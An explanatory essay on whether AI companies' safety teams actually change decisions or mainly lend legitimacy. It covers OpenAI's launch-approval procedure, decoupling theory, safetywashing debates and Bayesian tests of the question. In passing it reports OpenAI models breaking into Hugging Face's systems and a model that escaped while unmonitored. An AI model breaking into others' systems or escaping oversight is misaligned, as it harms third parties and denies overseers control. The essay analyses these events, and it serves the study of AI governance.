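# Whether AI Lab Safety Teams Act as Real Checks or as Reputational Assets

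## What safety teams do and what the dispute is about

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each has a safety team, whatever the company calls it, whose stated task is to find, measure or reduce the harm its models could do. Supporters credit these teams with changing what the companies build and release. Critics suspect that the teams mainly earn the companies trust, and that the products would be much the same without them.

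Alignment researchers try to make a model reliably do what its developers and users intend, and to notice when it does not. They study the internal workings of models, look for signs of deception and design monitors that read a model's reasoning while it works. Dangerous-capability testers check whether a model could, for example, walk a beginner through making a known biological weapon or break into well-defended computers without human guidance. Safeguards staff work against misuse by training models to refuse certain requests, scanning traffic for abuse and banning accounts. Policy staff write the usage rules, talk to governments and help draft the company's safety framework, the published rules that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards.

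In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed a preparedness team to forecast and measure catastrophic risks, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that police product use and report what they learn to the researchers. Anthropic similarly has alignment and interpretability researchers, a Frontier Red Team that tests for dangerous capabilities, and a Safeguards team that handles misuse. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment group does much of the company's long-range research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. The company also tests its Gemini models against its own Frontier Safety Framework.

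These organisational structures change. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy behind its safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Eight months later, Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but confirmed that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement now report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

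The jobs also carry different kinds of authority. Someone on a platform safety team can decide to ban an account. An alignment researcher who publishes a worrying result may influence a decision about a product but doesn't make it. Most of the argument concerns a third situation, in which safety staff give their views on a model the company wants to release.

### From test result to launch

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the fullest public account of how the company handles that situation. It covers three areas of capability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two thresholds in each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical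 threshold opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent.

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model that has become good at hacking. Staff first run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, they have set in advance a score that would suggest the model is near a threshold. They compile the results and any caveats into a Capabilities Report. The testers have no say over the release at this point, but they have a good deal of influence because they choose how hard to push the model and how to word their findings.

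The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, which might include expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. It weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so test scores alone don't settle the finding. This finding is the closest the safety side comes to deciding something, because OpenAI's own rules require sufficient safeguards before release if a model counts as High, and during development as well if it counts as Critical.

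If the group finds that the model is High, staff then write a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. OpenAI notes that this pair of reports parallels Anthropic's practice under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The advisory group reads the Safeguards Report and considers what comparable models from other developers already make possible. It can then recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI instructs the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

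All of this is advice. What OpenAI calls Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and an appendix states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership, whose plans the group reviews, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who settles any question the group itself must decide.

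The board of directors sits above the chief executive and, on paper, can reverse a decision where necessary, although its members are the furthest from the test results. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see how the process runs, demand reports and review decisions, but the written procedure does not require its approval before a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

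After a major launch, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, usually in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Employees may ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. Outsiders have no such right, and the framework contains no promise to publish the recommendation, so if the chief executive rejected one, the public might never learn of it.

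OpenAI is revising this procedure. It announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI cited its models' break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the possibility that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. No finished replacement appears to have come out by mid-November 2026.

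The direction of the revision, toward earlier review, is clearer than its text. An approval procedure built around launches does little about a model that causes trouble before anyone proposes to release it. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI proposed to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) continues, and said that a framework to codify this was in progress. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was presenting its controls stage by stage, from research through internal use to public release. More points of review give a safety team more chances to change something, but whether it would have more authority at those points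 depends on who gets the final say in the new text.

### Real checks and reputational assets

A procedure like this one tells us who may give input and who may decide, but it doesn't tell us whether the input affects the decision. To judge that, we need to compare what the lab decided with what it would have decided without the input.

A safety team was a real check on a company's decision if the team's judgement led the company to decide differently than it would have without the team, given the same executives, lawyers, competitors and customers. A cancelled launch counts, but so does a delay, a stronger filter or a smaller group of first users. Changes that cost money or slow the company down are stronger evidence of a real check, since almost any company will follow safety advice that does neither.

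Under this definition, formal power is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety team to be a real check. OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, but it would be a real check if the chief executive regularly followed advice that he would not have arrived at alone. A team with a veto would not be one if it approved everything and nobody anticipated its objections. It is also not enough that a company did what its safety team wanted, because the team changed nothing if the lawyers would have delayed the launch anyway. Some of the most effective checking leaves no trace, because a product manager who expects an objection may quietly drop the plan.

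Strictly speaking, a team is a check on particular decisions. Calling it a check in general means that it changes decisions reasonably often and that some of those decisions matter. The definition doesn't require the changes to be wise, so a team that delayed harmless products and approved dangerous ones would still be a real check, though a bad one.

A safety team is a reputational asset if its existence brings the company trust, recruits or lighter regulation. We can again imagine the team gone, but this time we ask whether good candidates would turn down job offers, customers would hesitate or legislators would press harder. The team can bring these benefits even if nobody at the company planned them, and its members may be entirely sincere.

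One definition concerns decisions and the other concerns benefits to the company, so a team can meet both, only one or neither. The examples in the table are invented.

| | The team brings the company trust, recruits or lighter regulation | The team brings no such benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **The team changes decisions** | Testers find that a model gives usable help with poisons. The company holds the launch for six weeks to build a filter, and a hospital chain later cites the testers' published work when it signs a contract. | Four engineers with no public profile review requests to connect models to company servers. They turn down one in five, and nobody outside the building has heard of them. |
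| **The team does not change decisions** | A celebrated research group publishes papers and testifies at hearings. Executives set the release dates before they read its reports and have never moved one because of them. | After a reorganisation, two employees inherit an inbox for safety concerns. Managers ignore their summaries, and the company has never mentioned the inbox in public. |

The large developers' safety teams are well known, and the companies mention them often, so most of the teams probably bring at least some reputational benefit. The dispute is therefore about which row they belong in. A company's advertising of its safety team is weak evidence for the critic, because a company would also advertise a team that worked. Good research by the team is weak evidence for the company, because it is compatible with either row.

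The answer also need not be the same across the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have different owners, and their safety teams may have different access to the chief executive. Within one company, the people who ban abusive accounts may change outcomes every day while the people who study long-term risks never affect a launch, or the reverse. A team can move from one row to another when a new executive arrives, a competitor releases a stronger model or the company divides the team's work among other groups.

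### Where the accusation comes from

The suspicion is older than the current generation of AI companies. Around 2018 and 2019, technology firms and governments were publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI, and some academics objected that these were taking the place of law. Ben Wagner's chapter *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) discussed "ethics-washing" and the use of ethical commitments as an alternative to binding rules. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means advertising small environmental gestures to distract from larger damage. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger brought it to a wider audience with *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and complained that the group had softened its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never permit, before publishing its guidelines.

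In July 2022 Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI safety in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many safety researchers write. Metzinger was addressing policymakers and the public, whereas Scholl's readers were people who worked on AI safety or hoped to, including some who might take jobs at the companies in question. Safetywashing in this sense means presenting work or structures as improving safety when they mainly improve how safe the company looks. The charge can apply even if the safety team does some real safety work. Sociologists of organisations use a related but more general term, decoupling, for a gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does in practice.

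### Who needs to know

Regulators have the most direct interest, because current law relies on rules that the companies write for themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, serves both as the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and as a public summary of the one for the European Union's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself determines whether the risk is acceptable, informed by its Safety Advisory Group. For more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment, the document refers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* described above, under which the chief executive appoints the advisory group and may overrule it. The state gets expert supervision at very little cost if that group is a real check,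 but otherwise has less protection than the paperwork suggests.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations. The same week, OpenAI named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will examine its models and safeguards with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under a White House accord. Outside assessors are useful to a regulator partly because they do not depend on the company's safety team for their view of the company.

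People considering a job on a safety team must usually choose before they can see any of the company's internal decisions. Many could work at a university, a government institute or a non-profit instead, perhaps for less money. If the team is a real check, joining it may be among the most effective things they could do. If it only brings the company trust, their own reputations add to that trust, and they may help the company hire others who share their worries.

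Customers face a milder version of the same difficulty. A bank or hospital that builds a service on another company's model can test how well the model performs the tasks it needs, but it can rarely reproduce the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities or inspect the developer's safeguards. It therefore relies partly on the developer's assurances, which are more credible if someone inside the developer could delay the product when tests went badly.

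## The argument that safety teams mainly supply legitimacy, and the replies

A bank or hospital that cannot repeat a developer's tests has to judge the developer by something it can see, and a safety team is easy to see. It has a name, a list of publications and sometimes famous members. Critics who regard safety teams as reputational assets start from this point. Their argument runs as follows:

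1. Outsiders cannot observe directly how safe an AI company's conduct is, so they judge the company by its structures, such as its teams, policies and procedures.
2. A structure earns trust whether or not it has any power over decisions.
3. Giving a safety team power is costly while companies are racing one another.
4. So companies will tend to keep the team and withhold the power.

Sociologists call this trust legitimacy, the belief among outsiders and staff that an organisation's conduct is proper and so needs less scrutiny. The argument can hold even if nobody lies, because executives may believe in their safety team and still decide before each launch that it is a bad time to follow its advice.

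The fourth line is the conclusion, and it doesn't quite follow from the other three. A company will keep a team if the trust it brings is worth more than the team costs to run. It will also give the team power if

*extra trust + avoided losses + retained staff > cost of delay*

The extra trust is how much more outsiders would trust a powerful team than a powerless one. The avoided losses are the accidents and lawsuits that a powerful team would prevent, and the retained staff are people who would quit if the company ignored them. Premise 2 implies that the extra trust is near zero, and premise 3 implies that the right-hand side is large. No premise covers avoided losses or retained staff, so the conclusion holds only if both are small. Most of the replies are attempts to show that at least one term on the left is larger than critics assume.

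### The theory behind the argument

The first two premises come from organisational sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations build so much formal structure when it does so little to direct the work. According to the standard theory, organisations draw up charts, offices and procedures because these coordinate work efficiently. Yet researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules, that managers never carried out some of their decisions, and that inspections were too vague to control anything.

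Meyer and Rowan answered that a structure can be worth having because of what other people believe about it. Once laws, professions and public opinion treat a kind of office as the proper way to handle a problem, an organisation without one looks negligent. They call these beliefs myths, because people take them for granted without checking what the office achieves. In one of their examples, a company needs safety rules and a safety department to avoid charges of negligence, and a No Smoking sign helps to protect it even if nobody enforces the ban. Economic forecasts, another of their examples, resemble system cards. Perhaps nobody reads or believes the forecasts a company commissions, but they reassure investors, and after a failure managers can point to them as proof that they decided prudently.

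Structures of this kind often get in the way of the work, but an organisation that abandoned them would lose trust. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations commonly respond by keeping the structure and decoupling it from the work. They state goals vaguely, leave judgement to professionals and avoid collecting figures that would expose the gap between the two. Hospitals, in their account, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates. For a safety team, the equivalent of a cure rate would be a record of how often its advice changed a decision.

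Decoupling needn't involve fraud, because it depends on colleagues assuming that everyone is doing their job in good faith. Boards, government agencies and other outsiders often assume the same, since accepting credentials is easier than inspecting the work.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly in organisations whose output is hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject a bad one, but it is much harder to show that a high-school graduate was badly taught. An AI company produces both kinds of output, since customers can judge a model's everyday work far more easily than its dangerous capabilities. We should therefore expect such a company to manage its product's performance tightly and its protection against rare disasters more loosely.

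DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field often come to resemble one another in structure as each tries to deal rationally with uncertainty. If they are right, the similarity between the safety teams and frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is poor evidence that the design works.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, added the role of courts. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she examined how American employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination but left unclear how employers had to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices and written policies as visible signs of compliance. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges then came to treat the presence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had largely written the standard by which courts judged them. The same could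 happen with AI laws that take a company's own safety framework as their starting point.

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec described how American law gives companies an incentive to appear compliant. In many fields, the law reduces or removes a company's liability if it had an "effective" internal compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, a programme's failure to stop an offence did not by itself prove the programme ineffective. Courts therefore looked at features such as codes, training and compliance officers, which a company can adopt without changing its conduct. Krawiec concluded that some companies would continue profitable but illegal conduct with less fear of liability. Companies that behave well would have to buy the same costly programmes, because a court would treat their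 absence harshly.

Krawiec thought that most managers were sincere about preventing violations, but she argued that the law rewards insincere managers as well. The problem is worse at AI companies in one respect. A compliance office at least tries to prevent illegal conduct, whereas much of what an AI safety team might advise against is lawful, so a company that ignores the advice may face no penalty unless something goes wrong.

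Meyer and Rowan's theory makes it reasonable to suspect decoupling in an AI company, but it does not show how common decoupling is there. They illustrated the theory with examples and proposed ways to test it, but did not measure how often organisations decouple, which later researchers have tried to do with statistics from other industries. Meyer and Rowan also declined to say whether decoupled structures are bad for society, and allowed that people who commit themselves to an ideal may serve it better in the long run than people whom managers inspect every day.

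### The claim that in-house safety research does harm

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics-washing as a practice in which ethics becomes a matter of communications while product plans and release cycles determine the real decisions. If that were the only problem, a safety team would waste money and talent but do no harm. Some critics go further and argue that safety researchers inside AI companies make the world less safe.

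Remmelt (2024) made this argument in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He argued that safety researchers cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the models, and that their techniques also help engineers build more capable products. He also argued that competition pulls both companies and researchers towards commercial work, and that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

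Remmelt's argument rests mainly on the fourth reason. An AI company depends on the rest of society to let it continue, because staff could leave, customers could stop buying and regulators could close it down. These people respond to how safe the company seems, so Remmelt separates perceived safety from actual safety. He believes that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe at the current pace of development, so in-house research adds little to actual safety but a good deal to perceived safety. He thinks restricting development would work better, but people will support restrictions only if they perceive danger. In his view, the researchers' work weakens the pressure for restrictions by making AI seem safer.

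Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the first and third reasons could make safety jobs less valuable but could hardly make them harmful. He added that if Remmelt was right, it would be better for AI companies to spend less on safety. He called this conclusion "galaxy-brained" and wanted robust arguments for it. He then summarized Remmelt's case as the claim that a safety team's work changes perceived safety much more than actual safety, and Remmelt accepted the summary. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion would follow from that claim, but doubted that the claim was true.

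He had several reasons for doubt. Imperfect methods of controlling models might work long enough for AI systems to take over important safety research. People who worry about large-scale risks might also influence colleagues just by working among them, making the company take troubling signs more seriously. And good safety work could make a company look more dangerous, for example if its testers reported alarming capabilities in time for outsiders to react. Remmelt answered that such testing is excellent marketing, because clients conclude from it that the models are powerful enough to need a whole team watching them.

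Cotton-Barratt's last objection was stronger. He doubted that investors or regulators could tell a first-rate safety team from a mediocre one, in which case worse work would hardly lower perceived safety. Remmelt called this a fair argument. It also puts Remmelt's claim in conflict with the general argument about legitimacy. If a structure earns trust just by existing, one more good researcher adds almost nothing to that trust and can't do much harm through it. The researcher's own work can do harm in this way only if outsiders notice its quality, which requires them to observe more than premise 1 allows. Remmelt's claim is most plausible for a few celebrated researchers whose names and papers reach the public, and is weak as advice to everyone else.

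A second commenter, Derek Shiller, asked whether Remmelt would prefer the companies to have no safety staff. Remmelt said he would welcome staff who narrowed the models' intended uses, as engineers do with medical devices and aircraft, but would rather the companies did not fill "close-to-ceremonial roles". Shiller did not think it obvious that the roles were ceremonial, and argued that even a ceremonial one had uses. Its holder can learn what the company is doing, raise worries with colleagues over lunch, put concerns in writing, expose reckless behaviour, and be in place if internal politics change. Remmelt said that whistleblowing was the crux for him. He asked when employees would begin exposing bad practice, and said that if they did, he would have some hope that their presence did net good.

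Remmelt also criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, for listing jobs at AI companies without enough warning. Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that such jobs, including some outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. His colleague Conor Barnes later reported that the organisation had dropped one listing and restored accidentally removed links to an article on the risks.

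In *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025), Joe Rogero argued that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling". He credited Anthropic and DeepMind with valuable alignment research but thought it was too little and too late. He answered replies like Shiller's by arguing that companies show their most sensitive information only to senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and that evidence that alarms a specialist may not impress a legislator.

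Rogero also argues that safety research can itself do harm, which is separate from the question of reputation. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a way to align models with human wishes, but it also made chatbots far easier to sell. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues more generally that no technical advance is safe in itself, since an AI that reliably obeys its user will also obey one who wants help building something dangerous. A team could do this kind of harm even if it had no public profile or changed many of the lab's decisions. The argument therefore matters much more to whether someone should take the job than to whether the team is a real check.

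### What outsiders can see

Premise 1 is too strong. Users notice when a model invents facts, independent researchers publish ways around its refusals, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face leaves traces on the victim's computers. It is much more plausible for rare and severe harms, where a company with a clean record may have been either careful or lucky.

Control of information also matters. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies define safety, assess themselves against their own definition, interpret the results, and answer to no outside forum for their safety decisions. With so little other evidence, people rely on symbols. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) applies Meyer and Rowan's theory to companies that exaggerate their use of AI, and argues that people with little technical knowledge infer competence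 from what companies claim. That study concerns claims about capability, but claims about safeguards are no easier for a layperson to judge.

The most direct reply to premise 1 is that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research give customers something to judge by other than the developer's structures. Meyer and Rowan, however, expected inspection itself to become a ceremony that reassures outsiders simply because it took place. The objection therefore limits the premise to harms that no independent body has measured. It would defeat the premise entirely if evaluators could test for the worst harms and publish whatever they found.

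### Whether a powerless team keeps its value

Premise 2 depends on the audience. A legislator who meets a company's head of safety at a hearing may never learn whether executives listen to that person. The team's members will learn within months, and they can tell friends whom the company would like to hire. A powerless team should therefore lose its value first among staff and recruits, and only much later, if ever, among customers and politicians.

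Krawiec's point about imitation explains why a company might not bother to give its safety team power. Suppose two companies have equally impressive safety teams, but only one team has power. If customers can't tell the difference, they will trust both companies equally, and the company with the powerful team will have to accept delays without gaining any extra trust. It could distinguish itself only with a signal that is hard to fake, such as publishing every recommendation its executives rejected. Premise 2 therefore holds only for signals that are easy to fake. Critics can keep the premise in this narrower form, but they would have to give it up if hard-to-fake signals became normal.

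*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a safety team at a leading AI company, warned that such work might serve as publicity for the company while doing nothing for safety. A researcher at one of the leading companies replied in the comments that this was a real problem, but not a big one for people who work on the risk of human extinction, because most people find that subject strange and a company can get more goodwill for less money elsewhere. The researcher thought that staff who work on more familiar kinds of safety, or on sharing the benefits of AI, had more reason to worry.

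This is a good objection to the idea that publicity alone explains expensive long-term research. Another commenter replied that people who worry about extinction have influence where it matters, and that many of them are talented engineers whom the companies want to recruit. There may be no cheaper way to win them over. The objection therefore narrows the legitimacy argument, since long-term alignment research may impress recruits even though it is a poor way to impress the public. Recruits are also the people most likely to discover whether the team has any influence.

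### What power costs and when safety pays

A safety team with power can delay a company by weeks in a market where rivals release models constantly. Premise 3 is true mainly of advice that would delay a product or make it less useful, because a company can add a clearer warning without falling behind. But such advice is also the better test of a real check, so narrowing the premise doesn't help the companies much.

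A stronger reply grants that delay is costly but points to the losses that safety prevents. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. No company could make money from such a robot, so any company would want someone with the authority to stop it. When harms are visible, quick and easy to trace to the product, the step from premise 3 to the conclusion fails because the avoided losses exceed the cost of delay.

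The reply is weaker for catastrophes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and that a delay costing $200 million would remove the risk. The expected damage is $500 million, so society should want the delay. But if the company can pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $50 million, and on financial grounds alone it should release the model without delay. The gap between the company's expected loss and society's is largest for the severe harms that safety frameworks cover.

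Even a company that would bear the full loss may decide badly. Krawiec noted that managers can collect the benefits of misconduct while suffering few of the losses. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) adds that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. It compares AI companies' self-assessment with the self-certification that a congressional investigation identified as a central cause of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that standards can slip even if everyone acts in good faith. An incident can quickly strengthen a safety team, but a long period without one tends to weaken the team's case, even if its work is the reason nothing happened.

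### How a team could gain power anyway

The remaining objections are to the conclusion. Critics who raise them accept that a company may have set up its safety team for show, but argue that the company will not be able to keep the team powerless.

Researchers can leave, and a company that ignores them may lose people it cannot replace. The strength of this threat depends on how scarce they are. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes the field as short of talent, yet also reports that many more people want these jobs than the companies can hire. Both can be true if experienced researchers are rare and capable beginners are common. Unsold shares also give staff a reason to stay and to judge the company's risks more leniently. The threat to leave therefore gives some individuals power and limits how far a company can ignore them. It gives the team as an institution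 much less power, and a departure that changes nothing leaves the team with one fewer critic. The best test of whether this pressure works is what happened when staff tried to use it.

A safety team hired for its reputation may gain real power if its members stay. Although Meyer and Rowan emphasised ceremony, they noted that a unit's internal power rises as it does well on ceremonial measures such as outside prestige. They also argued that people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's ideals commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. At an AI company, executives might hire respected researchers because it looks good. The researchers would write the tests, and soon nobody else would understand them. Product managers would start asking for results early to avoid surprises, and regulators would learn whom to call. An executive who later wanted to overrule the team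 would have to explain the decision to people who had come to expect the team's approval.

A safety team can also become a weaker check. A safety researcher who spends years among people optimistic about their product may come to share their view, as the post on joining a safety team warned. A reorganisation can quickly scatter the team's allies and expertise. So the account shows that a team created for show doesn't have to remain powerless, but not that such teams usually gain power. Showing that would require following particular teams over several years.

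Public promises can also bind a company. When a company publishes a safety framework, its staff can cite it in meetings, and journalists and prosecutors can hold the company to it. Breaking such a promise may do the company serious harm, even though making it took little effort. But the company usually wrote the framework and can rewrite it, as OpenAI is doing with its own. As long as companies can do this, promises only limit the conclusion that safety teams mainly supply legitimacy, because they make a team harder to ignore but a company can still ignore it. A promise that a court could enforce and the company could not amend alone would do more, because it would move part of the decision outside the company.

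Finally, some executives may simply care about safety and accept the cost. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which is otherwise scathing about voluntary commitments, reports that AI companies have built more safety infrastructure than any law required, and that several have delayed or restricted releases because of their own evaluations. These cases refute the claim that companies never act on safety judgements. But the argument's conclusion is about a tendency, which can hold despite exceptions. To refute it, supporters of safety teams would have to show that costly concessions are common and that the teams' judgement caused them.

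### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect AI companies to employ well-paid safety researchers, publish their papers and adopt inexpensive safeguards. They disagree about situations in which the actions that earn trust differ from those that improve safety.

| Situation | If the team mainly supplies legitimacy | If the team is a real check |
|---|---|---|
| Following the team's advice would be expensive, and no outsider would ever learn that the company had ignored it. | Executives usually reject the advice. | Executives follow it in a fair share of cases. |
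| Public interest in AI risk fades while the models become more dangerous. | The team loses staff, money or standing. | The team's resources keep pace with the danger. |
| A regulator asks in confidence which recommendations executives rejected. | The company has kept no such record, or offers research papers and test results instead. | The company has the record and can explain each decision. |
| The team has been in place for several years. | Product managers still consult it shortly before launch. | Product managers consult it early and abandon some plans because they expect an objection. |

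If the replies about liability and visible harm are right, a company's safety staff would have considerable power over fraud, abusive accounts and embarrassing answers, where mistakes hurt the company itself and it soon hears about them. Staff who work on rare catastrophes would have much less, although their work made the teams famous. Neither side's argument, in its simple form, predicts this difference.

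## How an observable sign can tell a check from a reputational function

Outsiders rarely observe the situations in which the two accounts differ. They have to use signs such as a resignation letter, a late launch or a growing list of safety staff to judge whether the team has any influence, and most such signs fit both accounts.

If a company truthfully reports that its executives have never overruled the safety team, the executives may follow whatever the team advises, or the team may have learned which requests would be refused and stopped making them. Frequent overruling is also ambiguous, because a team that loses five arguments a year is at least asking for things that cost money. A resignation in protest may come from a principled team that usually gets its way, or from a team whose members had no other way to make themselves heard.

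Scholars of American government met the same difficulty. Many believed that regulatory agencies had escaped the control of Congress, partly because Congress rarely held hearings on them. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran pointed out that an agency that fears punishment will do what Congress wants, so Congress will seldom need to punish it. We should therefore expect Congress to intervene rarely whether it has full control or none.

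### Comparing probabilities

An ambiguous sign can still carry information if it is more probable under one account than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the sign if the team is a real check, divided by its probability if the team is only a reputational asset. A ratio above 1 favours the real check, a ratio below 1 favours the reputational asset, and a sign with a ratio of exactly 1 is useless. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives

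*odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio*

Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, applied this rule to process tracing, a method social scientists use to work out the causes of a single case from detailed evidence. They insist on naming the rival hypotheses. "Not a real check" is too vague, because it could describe a team that executives ignore, a team that influences only low-stakes decisions, or a team that repeats what the lawyers have already decided. The example below compares a team that regularly changes high-stakes decisions with a team that brings the company trust but hardly ever changes one.

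The numbers in this example are invented. We start at even odds, 1 to 1, that a company's safety team is a real check rather than only a reputational asset. Within a few years, a member of the team resigns and alleges that executives neglected safety. Even an influential team loses some arguments, so we give this a probability of 0.3 if the team is a real check and 0.5 if it is only a reputational asset. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the odds that the team is a real check fall to 0.6 to 1, a probability of about 38%.

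The company also gives up a finished product and credits the safety team's advice. We give this a probability of 0.3 if the team is a real check and 0.05 if it is a reputational asset, since the company might then do it for publicity or to drop a weak product. The ratio of 6 raises the odds to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to 1, so the probability that the team is a real check is 3.6 / 4.6, or about 78%.

Giving up the product is strong evidence of a real check because it would be rare at a company with a decorative team. It would also be fairly rare at a company with a real check, so its absence is much weaker evidence against one. If we had looked for such a decision and found none, the ratio would have been 0.7 / 0.95, or 0.74, which would lower a 50% probability of a real check only to about 42%.

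When we multiplied the two ratios, we assumed that the resignation did not affect the chance of the second sign. Fairfield and Charman stress that we must judge each new sign given the signs already counted. Suppose the researcher resigned over this very product, newspapers reported it, and the company dropped the product a month later. A company with a decorative team now has a strong reason to drop the product, so we might raise the probability that it does so from 0.05 to 0.2 and leave the probability for a company with a real check at 0.3. The second ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, and the odds end at 0.9 to 1, slightly lower than where we began. If two close colleagues resign after the same meeting and tell the same story, the second resignation may also add almost nothing to the first.

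The result is also sensitive to the numbers we chose.

| What we change in the example | Final odds | Probability of a real check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| A company with a decorative team gives up a finished product with probability 0.15 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| The same company does so with probability 0.02 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The resignation is equally probable under both accounts | 6 to 1 | 86% |
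| We start at 1 to 4 against a real check | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| The product is dropped because of the publicity over the resignation, as described above | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |

Fairfield and Charman recommend varying the starting odds in this way, and concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is partly arbitrary. They also suggest a standard for decisive evidence equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, far above the two signs' combined ratio of 3.6. The exercise is mainly useful for locating disagreements. A critic and a supporter who look at the same abandoned product may find that they disagree only about how often a company would abandon one for show.

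### Why the cost of a sign matters

The economics of signalling explains when a company whose safety team is only for show would not give up a product, even if doing so earns trust.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones. A good worker's output is worth 2 and a poor worker's is worth 1. Education in his example teaches nothing useful, but each unit of it costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker a half, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain level of education and 1 to everybody else. Reaching that level raises a worker's wage by 1, so a poor worker will not study if the level is above 1, while a good worker will study if it is below 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education cost both groups the same, no level would separate them.

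A sign helps distinguish a real check from a reputational asset when it is harder to produce for a company that keeps its safety team for reputation than for one that uses the team as a check. Expense alone isn't enough. A large payroll is weak evidence of influence because a company pays its safety researchers the same salaries whether or not executives read their reports.

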